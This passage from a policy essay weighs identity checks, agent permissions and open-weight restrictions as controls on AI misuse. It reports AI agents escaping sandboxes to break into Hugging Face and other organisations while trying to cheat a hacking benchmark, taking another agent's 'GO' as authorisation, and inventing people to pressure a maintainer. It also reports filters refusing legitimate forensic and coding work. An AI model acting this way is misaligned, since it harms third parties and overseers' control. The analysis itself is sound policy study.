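The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, legitimate users lost almost three weeks of access because of the order, while other models with the ability that prompted it remained available. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The episode shows what can happen when a rule requires an identity check that a host cannot perform. It does not show that identity checks fail, since Anthropic had no suitable check in place.

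### Vetted access

Many hackers have got past safeguards by posing as authorised security testers. A provider that verifies its customers' identities has better information than one that relies on claims typed into a prompt. This is the best argument for vetted access, and it applies even if identity checks have no effect on crime elsewhere.

In April 2026, OpenAI said that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)). The following month it described three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a published software flaw:

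| Level | Who gets it | Response in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Declines to write a working exploit |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Writes one for a test system, but declines to attack a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger verification | Builds a workflow for testing a live target |

OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from activities such as stealing credentials or spreading malware. It also requires individuals with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because a vetted account would be valuable to a thief.

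These examples show that verification changes what a model will do, but not how much defensive work the programme made possible or how many attackers it kept out. To help measure this, OpenAI could publish how many applicants it rejected, how many verified accounts it later banned, and how often its models still mistakenly refused verified users. Vetting can also fail, as the early leak of access to Mythos Preview showed.

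Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows that relying on filters alone can hinder legitimate users. After the June order, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had already set its filters to stop many requests that were probably benign, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found them too broad. The statement gives no rate of mistaken refusals. A volunteer maintainer who was not among the few partners with access to Mythos 5 was subject to the filters with no exemption.

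### South Korea's real-name law

The best-studied natural experiment on online anonymity concerns insults posted on South Korean websites. In July 2007, South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify users' identities before letting them post. It lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Sites could still display nicknames, so the law resembled an AI company's identity check in that the host knew the user's name but the public did not.

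Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* compares two political forums for 60 days before and after the law took effect. One forum displayed nicknames and the other had always displayed real names. The paper also covers the same months of 2006, before the law existed. The table gives the share of posts containing swear words.

| Forum and year | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
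|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 (law introduced) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 (law introduced) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points on the nickname forum in 2007, while it hardly changed on the real-name forum. Deterrence would produce this pattern. But swearing on the real-name forum had fallen by 1.7 points in 2006 without any law, so a change of this size can also happen for other reasons.

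It is also unclear whether individuals changed their behaviour. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.7 percent did so again in the month after, compared with 30.2 percent in the same period of 2006. Part of the overall fall may therefore have come from a change in who posted. Over six months the share of posts with swear words fell further, to 3.26 percent, but the monthly number of such posts rose from about 1,025 to 1,351 because people posted much more.

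The measured effect could also be too small. Most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up, so many existing users did not lose their anonymity when the law took effect. Cho and Kim may have measured a reaction to the law's publicity and penalties more than to identification itself.

The Korean regulator's own study found an even smaller change. Malicious comments fell by 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012), which summarises a TechCrunch article and does not make clear whether the figure is in percentage points.

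The harm to privacy was easier to see. In 2011, hackers allegedly stole the personal details of a reported 35 million South Koreans from SK Communications, which ran two popular websites. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. Large sites had collected identities before 2007, so the law did not create all of this exposure, but it prevented them from stopping.

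In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that the judges thought it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. *Real name policy arguments online*, an unsigned web article, gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning on the evidence. The court found no adequate proof that abuse had decreased. It noted that websites had other ways to manage malicious posts, that the authorities could already trace people through their network addresses, and that users were moving to foreign sites.

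The judges considered much the same questions that arise with AI, namely whether the law deterred abuse, whether it was needed for tracing, and whether people could avoid it. They did not have to consider vetted access, because commenting on a website is not a dangerous capability that a host can reserve for specialists.

The Korean results apply best to casual misuse. Someone asking a chatbot for a sexual image of a classmate might hesitate if the host has their name, as might someone typing an insult on impulse. X's decision to limit Grok's image creation to paying users isn't a test of this, because it introduced a price as well as a payment record.

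The results are much weaker evidence about planned crimes. A Korean commenter who moved to a foreign site might lose the local audience, while a hacker who switches to a private copy of a model loses nothing if the copy is good enough. Readers can also see and report abusive comments, but usually only the host can see a harmful prompt, so a name on file is useful only if the host detects the misuse.

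### Checks on rented computers

People who run large models privately often have to rent the hardware, so governments can also require identification when they rent it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud computing. Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm, explains that providers of rented computing infrastructure would have had to create customer identification programmes. The proposal also covered their foreign resellers. It drew on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers and a 2023 order about AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

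The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce responsible for the proposal, compared it with "know your customer" rules in other industries. The proposal's stated aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still lists the text as proposed, so there is no before-and-after evidence of its effect.

Such a rule could identify some people whom checks at AI companies miss, including someone who rents dozens of chips to run Kimi K3. It would not affect someone who runs a smaller model at home, and a determined user might rent from a provider in another country. A cloud company may also know who is paying for a machine but not what the model on it is doing. The rule would therefore have helped trace an attacker mainly after investigators had linked the attack to a particular machine.

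### Privacy and narrower checks

The privacy objection to identity checks is that they link people's names to sensitive questions they could otherwise ask anonymously. Even a trustworthy company can lose its records to hackers or have to hand them to a court. Anthropic says it limits how long its verification company keeps users' documents, and that it shares the data further only when valid legal process requires it. These limits reduce the risk of misuse by Anthropic, but they can't protect someone whose own government demands the data. Caragliano notes in *Real Names and Responsible Speech* that governments have also used real-name registration to silence dissent.

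Checks exclude some people altogether. Anthropic accepts only physical identity documents, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions to its process.

OpenAI replies that general models with safeguards can remain broadly available while riskier capabilities require stronger verification. Under this approach, someone could ask about a rash anonymously but would have to show who they are to get working exploit code. A breach of the identity records would also expose thousands of security workers instead of millions of ordinary users.

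This answers much of the objection, but how much depends on which uses require identification. If filters mistake ordinary programming for hacking, ordinary programmers will have to identify themselves or accept a weaker model. The requirement can also expand, as it did in South Korea, which first required real-name verification on election forums in 2005, then extended it to the largest websites in 2007 and later to smaller ones. The election rule stood until the Constitutional Court struck it down in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) for violating people's rights to speak anonymously and to control their personal information.

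With narrow checks, vetted users also give up some privacy beyond revealing their names. OpenAI may limit its most permissive models for customers who do not want it to retain their data, and Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to help it investigate misuse. A hospital's security team might have to choose between using a more capable hosted model and keeping evidence of a break-in on its own systems. An open-weight model would let the team keep the evidence there, if the model were good enough for the work.

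## Tool use: agents, intrusions and the permissions they were given

An identity check lets a provider know who sent a request, but it can't prevent an attack that nobody requested. In 2026, authorised staff were testing AI agents on hacking exercises when the agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations. The staff had not asked them to attack those organisations.

In such cases tool use was clearly necessary, because a model that can only write text cannot break into a server by itself. Removing the tools would also prevent almost all of the harm, because nobody intends an attack and so nobody would look for another way to carry it out. A criminal who loses an agent may go on attacking by hand, as Vapor Panda could have done, so part of the harm would remain.

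These attacks required tools, but they also required electricity, so necessity alone doesn't justify a restriction. Tools may also be used in a huge number of harmless cases, and a narrower limit might have prevented the harm with fewer drawbacks. Anyone who proposes a rule on tools therefore needs to know how often agents cause harm and which of their permissions contributed to it.

### The same model with different tools

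How much a tool helps depends on the task. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, a browser contributed to the gains in biology but hardly helped with hacking.

Limiting how long an agent may run could also reduce what it can do, without removing any of its tools. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a simulated network attack, and the model's results kept improving up to that limit. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but only where it already had access to the network.

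These results concern ability, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares how often a model misuses the access it has. OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it while working on a hacking exercise. It found that running the model inside the program that surrounds ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's standing instructions, could reduce the tendency to attack more than a hundredfold.

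That is a very large effect. If a model attacked its surroundings in 10 percent of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave one run in a thousand. But OpenAI reports the ratio without the two rates, and "can drop" suggests a favourable case. The surrounding program and the instructions also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show whether both versions of the agent had the same tools. Testing each change separately would show how much of the improvement comes from a sentence or two of instructions, which take little effort to add.

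### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The hacking exercise in OpenAI's case was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents could run code inside sandboxes and use an internal service that supplied software packages. They were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with agents working on other tasks.

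The agents got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though agents running Sol also took part. Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

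The agents were trying to cheat. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. Most of the agents already had the correct answer from material published online, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

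Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning. Another agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had paused treated this as permission.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the intrusion. One of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

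OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is good evidence that monitoring could have prevented the harm without removing the agents' tools. However, the test favours the monitoring system, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this investigation to make the system better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It may be less effective in the next incident if the agents behave differently.

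### OpenAI ends live internet access in training

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one.

Despite these changes, OpenAI paused training again in late September because an agent in a supposedly internet-free environment had reached another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had cut back its training systems' outside connections after July but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. OpenAI had other agents attack these services, and in almost every one they found flaws that gave them limited internet access.

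OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. It still lets models use browsers, operate computers and run code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The browser opens stored copies of web pages, so a model can practise searching without visiting a live site. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluation.

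OpenAI therefore kept the tools and removed a permission. A rule against any system with a browser would have banned this arrangement as well as the one that failed. A rule on live connections would distinguish between the two, but the September incident shows that someone would also have to test whether the connection is really closed.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's training and product controls once people use the model for real work.

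### Muse Spark 1.1 and the tests at Irregular

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test run by Irregular, a security start-up that several leading AI developers use. The model was not meant to have internet access. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for leaving the connection open. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the model had made changes to the hacked company's internal systems.

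Accounts differ on how much the model did to get online. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) mentions the misconfiguration but also writes that the model "gained unauthorized internet access" and left an environment meant to be isolated. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes internet access that was on by mistake, and Meta's explanation agrees. The difference matters for policy because testers need stronger barriers if the model defeated one, but need to check their configuration if access was already open.

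Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Irregular traces the later disclosures to the same problem that Anthropic had reported first. An exercise used an invented company name that happened to match a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site. This suggests that the incidents were not separate failures at three companies.

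Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of tests in Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation without internet access, but Claude entered the systems of three real organisations. The most serious case involved credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems, one belonging to a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

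The three Claude models behaved differently when evidence appeared that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that the three situations differed and were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

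Irregular disabled the exercise, expanded human review of what models do during tests, and said it needed to recheck invented names before each run. Anthropic plans more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. Meta was still investigating in August, SiliconANGLE reported, and promised to publish more when it finished. Blunt Rochester asked the company to explain by 7 September what it was changing.

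### AISI's test with an open connection

In the third case, AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models. It ran a hacking challenge a total of 122 times across seven models.

In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or services outside the exercise. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

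The agents had instructions about which simulated networks to attack and which systems to leave alone, but OpenAI (2026) notes that nobody had told them how they could and could not use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. That resembles the Hugging Face case, where unsolved tasks drove most of the activity. AISI does not regard this as the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

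AISI stopped the test within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test itself. It is now building one. It will also limit what agents can connect to, check that each task has a permitted solution, and require staff to justify internet access each time.

### How often agents go wrong

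Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude entered a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500. Its review is more useful than a list of incidents because it includes the total number of runs. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations, but The Record points out that Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents.

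AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or about 8 percent, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted successful entries into real systems, while AISI counted any action outside the exercise, including failed ones. AISI also gave every agent an open connection and a long, difficult task, while the agents in most of Anthropic's runs may have had little reason to go online.

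The rate within AISI's test varied a great deal by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All of these agents had internet access, so access alone does not explain why some of them misused it. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used, so a few early decisions may account for much of the Mythos 5 figure.

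None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. Testers gave the agents hacking tasks and removed some of their safeguards, whereas most people ask an agent to fix a program or book a table. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions outside hacking exercises, by a long-running model that the company's staff were using on a limited basis. OpenAI paused access, then restored it with monitoring of whole tasks and more control for users.

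How often people intervene in agents' work is a poor measure of how often agents cause harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have prevented damage, but others may have answered a question or corrected a misunderstanding. The figure also excludes failed tasks.

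Even a very low rate of harm could matter because people use agents so often. If, to take an invented example, one ordinary task in a million ended with an agent damaging somebody else's system, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 10 cases a day. A company that sells agents could estimate the real rate by reviewing a random sample of finished tasks. It would need to publish both the number of harmful actions and the number of tasks reviewed, as Anthropic did for its test runs. The sample would have to be very large, because at a rate of one in a million, 100,000 tasks would probably contain no cases.

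### Which limit would have been enough

Removing every tool would have prevented all of these incidents, but also the tests. The table compares narrower limits. Its entries on what might have happened under those limits are judgements, because nobody has rerun the incidents with one limit changed.

| Limit | Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live internet | Already the rule, but agents got past it | Already the intention, but the connection was open | Would have blocked the actions |
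| Clear instructions about what is off limits | Uncertain, since some agents went ahead despite doubts about authorisation | Anthropic thinks this would probably have worked | Might have helped |
| Monitoring during the run | Would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in, according to OpenAI | Difficult, because permitted attacks also look suspicious | Might have stopped the agents days earlier |
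| Human approval for contact with outside systems | Useful only if agents could not get around it | Would have exposed the open connection | Would have worked if the reviewer refused |

A rule against internet access would have changed only AISI's test. In the other two cases, OpenAI and Irregular already intended to keep the agents offline and thought they had, but either the barrier or the setup failed. A more useful rule would require testers to check the isolation before each run and watch for connections during it.

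Internet access also carries risks in testing, but Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate a model. AISI could measure this trade-off by repeating its challenge with an open connection, with access only to approved download sites, and with no connection. If agents limited to approved sites solved as many tasks as those with an open connection and took no outside actions, open access would have added danger without improving the test.

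Human approval is hard to apply to every command. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 17,000 events at Hugging Face would need about 142 hours, and people who had to approve every command would probably start clicking without reading. Approval makes more sense for a few consequential steps, such as publishing code, sending a message or connecting to a system for the first time. It must also come through a channel that agents can't write to, or another agent's "GO" may count as permission. The open-source maintainer who rejected the code in AISI's case shows that approval can work well when a person has time to look at one proposed change.

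Permissions can also separate reading a web page from submitting a form, which a general rule on browsing would treat alike. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide through a police department's website. An agent that could only read pages would still have been able to do research, but would not have sent the tip. Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training.

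A rule on public release would not have prevented the main incidents, because all of them involved closed models under test. OpenAI (2026) says the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was never intended for release. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol were running without some of the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, a government worried about such accidents would need rules on how companies test and use models internally.

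In October, the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Notification should make the count of incidents more complete, though it does not prevent intrusions. Calculating the rate of incidents would also require companies to report how many runs they carried out with each kind of access.

Limits on permissions work best against accidents, because the person running the agent wants them to hold. Someone who intends an attack will grant the agent whatever it needs, as the hacker in Unit 42's case did. A host can still restrict the tools it supplies and refuse suspicious instructions. But an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model chooses every permission, and OpenAI expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face incident soon. Limits on the attacker's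 side would then offer little protection, and targets would have to rely on the permissions they grant in their own systems, such as which accounts can change a database and who has to approve new code.

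## The objection that such rules target channels and not misuse

Limits on open weights, anonymous access and tool use are feature-based rules, which apply to a technical property of a model or service regardless of what people do with it. A ban on publishing a model that is good at hacking is one example. Use-based rules, such as the law against breaking into computers, apply to a harmful act regardless of the model or channel used.

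Many critics of feature-based rules would rather rely on use-based ones. The largest group of critics signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA's early copy of the letter has 25 signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the files and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

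### Punishing the act

a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer, but lawmakers don't write separate rules for how to make hammers. a16z, also called Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and it signed the letter.

Fake product reviews would be hard to catch with a rule on models. A genuine customer and a spammer can ask a model for the same paragraph, so nobody can tell from the request which of them is lying, and the fraud happens when the spammer posts the review. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on such reviews, which the commission does not enforce against the makers of AI models.

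Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 review of evidence on open models, and Arvind Narayanan object that limits on releases burden companies whose tools somebody might misuse rather than the people who misuse them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe a precedent from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

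However, punishing the act requires investigators to find the person who did it. X at least had account records for the users who asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Investigators have much less evidence for tracing someone who makes the same images with a private copy of a model. Even when investigators can name a group, as CrowdStrike did with Vapor Panda, its members may live where no foreign court can reach them.

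A penalty also deters better when offenders are more likely to be caught. Suppose a fraud earns $10,000 and the police catch 2 percent of the people who commit it. To deter someone who thinks only about money, the penalty would have to be more than $500,000. If the police caught half, just over $20,000 would be enough. Use-based rules therefore work better when offenders are easy to trace, and tracing them may require logs or identity checks, which are controls on the channel.

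No penalty can undo a pandemic, and someone willing to start one may not fear prison. Jérémie Harris made a related argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca), saying that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose system, so he compared regulating it one use at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole.

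The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are also hard to treat as misuse, because nobody had decided to attack the organisations. A court could still hold a developer or a testing company liable for carelessness, but the case would be about how the company ran its model, and no user would have broken a rule.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulating models and regulating uses may both fail to address the most worrying risks of frontier AI. It recommends regulating large developers themselves, as governments already do with companies in finance and insurance. This could cover internal testing, where the worst of the break-ins began, but not someone who modifies a downloaded model at home.

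In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, proposes separate duties for everyone who controls a step between training a model and using it. He compares this to road safety, where governments set standards for cars, give driving tests and license bars. A model's developer would be responsible for testing it, and a company that builds an agent for the agent's permissions.

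Some critics of restrictions on open weights support controls on hosted access. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics wants companies that sell access to models to police it, because they can see how customers create accounts, pay and use the service (Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Two months earlier, he had called identity checks for some high-end access "at least worth considering" (Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*). His proposal fits the case of the resellers that used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, but it doesn't help with a private copy of a model, because no company hosts it.

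### Attackers will use something else

The critics' second argument is that a restriction binds only people who obey it, because attackers will get the same capability elsewhere. Stout points out that anyone can copy weights at almost no cost and that copies are already all over the world. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium that is hard to make or obtain. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and estimate that withholding a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. They argue that governments seeking a longer delay would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open weights and then on hosted access to capable models.

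Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In a statement for Anthropic, he wrote that such a ban would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

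Substitution is a weaker objection to that proposal, because the proposal applies before a model is published. An attacker who would ignore a ban on using a model can't download one that hasn't been released. But the attacker can wait for another developer's model, including one from a country with no such requirement. Amodei therefore says testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it would also be at risk.

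A ban on use might not even bind people who obey the law. According to Stout, adding a developer to the Entity List restricts American exports to that developer but does not prevent an American from downloading its model. A president might use emergency economic powers instead, but the law that grants them exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

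*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the substitution argument. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open weights but would outlaw particular models that fail a safety assessment. He compares the substitution argument to the claim that if guns were banned, only outlaws would have them, and writes that many countries have banned guns and become safer. He adds that governments ban child abuse imagery even though some people break the law. He argues that a ban on a dangerous model would reach sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and would make the model much less attractive to ordinary companies and users.

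The comparison with guns is weak because guns, unlike model weights, are hard to copy. Abuse imagery is a closer match because it also consists of files. Bans have not eliminated it, but anyone looking for it has to find a hidden site and risk prison, which probably puts off some people.

MacCarthy also says attackers would have to download a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers. That is plausible for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent the chips to run them. But people can share smaller models privately and run them at home.

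The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but does very little against anyone who can train or steal a model. If so, the value of a restriction depends on how much harm less capable attackers do. In Commey's formal account of substitution, the amount of harm they do was also the input with the largest reported effect on controlled access.

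### What happened when drug makers lost an ingredient

Researchers have measured substitution more directly in the illegal drug trade. Methamphetamine makers use ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also in cold remedies. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. The drop in supply was large and sudden, and its cause was clear, so it made a good natural experiment.

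Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market and its harms before and after the crackdown.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
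| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |

Critics of restrictions can point to the recovery, because makers evidently found other supplies, but supporters can reply that the crackdown kept people out of hospital in the meantime. If admissions had halved at once and then recovered evenly over 18 months, the crackdown would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A temporary effect can therefore be worth having if the harm happens at a steady rate.

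The results also show why researchers should measure the harm they care about and not only access. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A government that had justified the crackdown as a way to cut burglary would have been disappointed, even though it sharply reduced the drug's supply.

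Later evidence suggests that the form of the market matters. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, studied state laws on over-the-counter medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. States introduced these laws at different times, which allowed a comparison between states with and without them. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36 percent. But fewer laboratories do not necessarily mean less drug use, since dealers can bring in supplies from elsewhere.

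Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where many small producers used to make the drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved after the government restricted the drug's ingredients. It concludes that the restriction did not necessarily reduce the drug market or poisonings. The AI equivalent would be a rule that stops hobbyists but leaves a professional reseller with more customers.

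Blemings and Cunningham reviewed this research in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (2024). They judged that precursor controls were probably cost-effective at first, but that makers of the drug adapted over the long run. Buyers of ordinary cold medicine still face the restrictions after the benefit has faded.

Drug makers use up these chemicals and need more for each batch, so cutting off a supplier affects people already in the business. A model file, by contrast, can be used any number of times. Removing it from Hugging Face doesn't stop people who have a copy from using it, and any one of them can supply everyone else. A rule that applies only after publication should therefore have much less effect than the 1995 crackdown.

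The comparison favours restrictions more before publication. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Likewise, few companies can train a leading AI model, and they need many advanced chips. Amodei argues that limited chip production makes export controls effective against Chinese developers. Stout replies that the controls have mostly slowed those developers while encouraging China to build its own chips. Both accept that physical equipment is easier to control than files, but they disagree about how long the controls can last.

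Attackers may also need access only once. Someone who uses methamphetamine regularly is affected every week the drug is scarce, so even a short interruption prevents some harm. A group planning one biological attack could wait several months for a comparable model and then do just as much damage. Delaying such a group helps only if it gives up or is caught, or if defenders use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on preparation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

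### Defenders who lose their tools

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while a local open model could cheaply check messages for phishing or review logs. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs, which feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs, have long outperformed people at finding some kinds of flaws and are free to download, yet they became standard defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that early internet worms gave attackers a clear advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

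Critics' best recent example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

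Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says the AI analysis took hours, where such work usually takes days, and that the attack data, including stolen credentials, never left its systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models before the two companies made contact.

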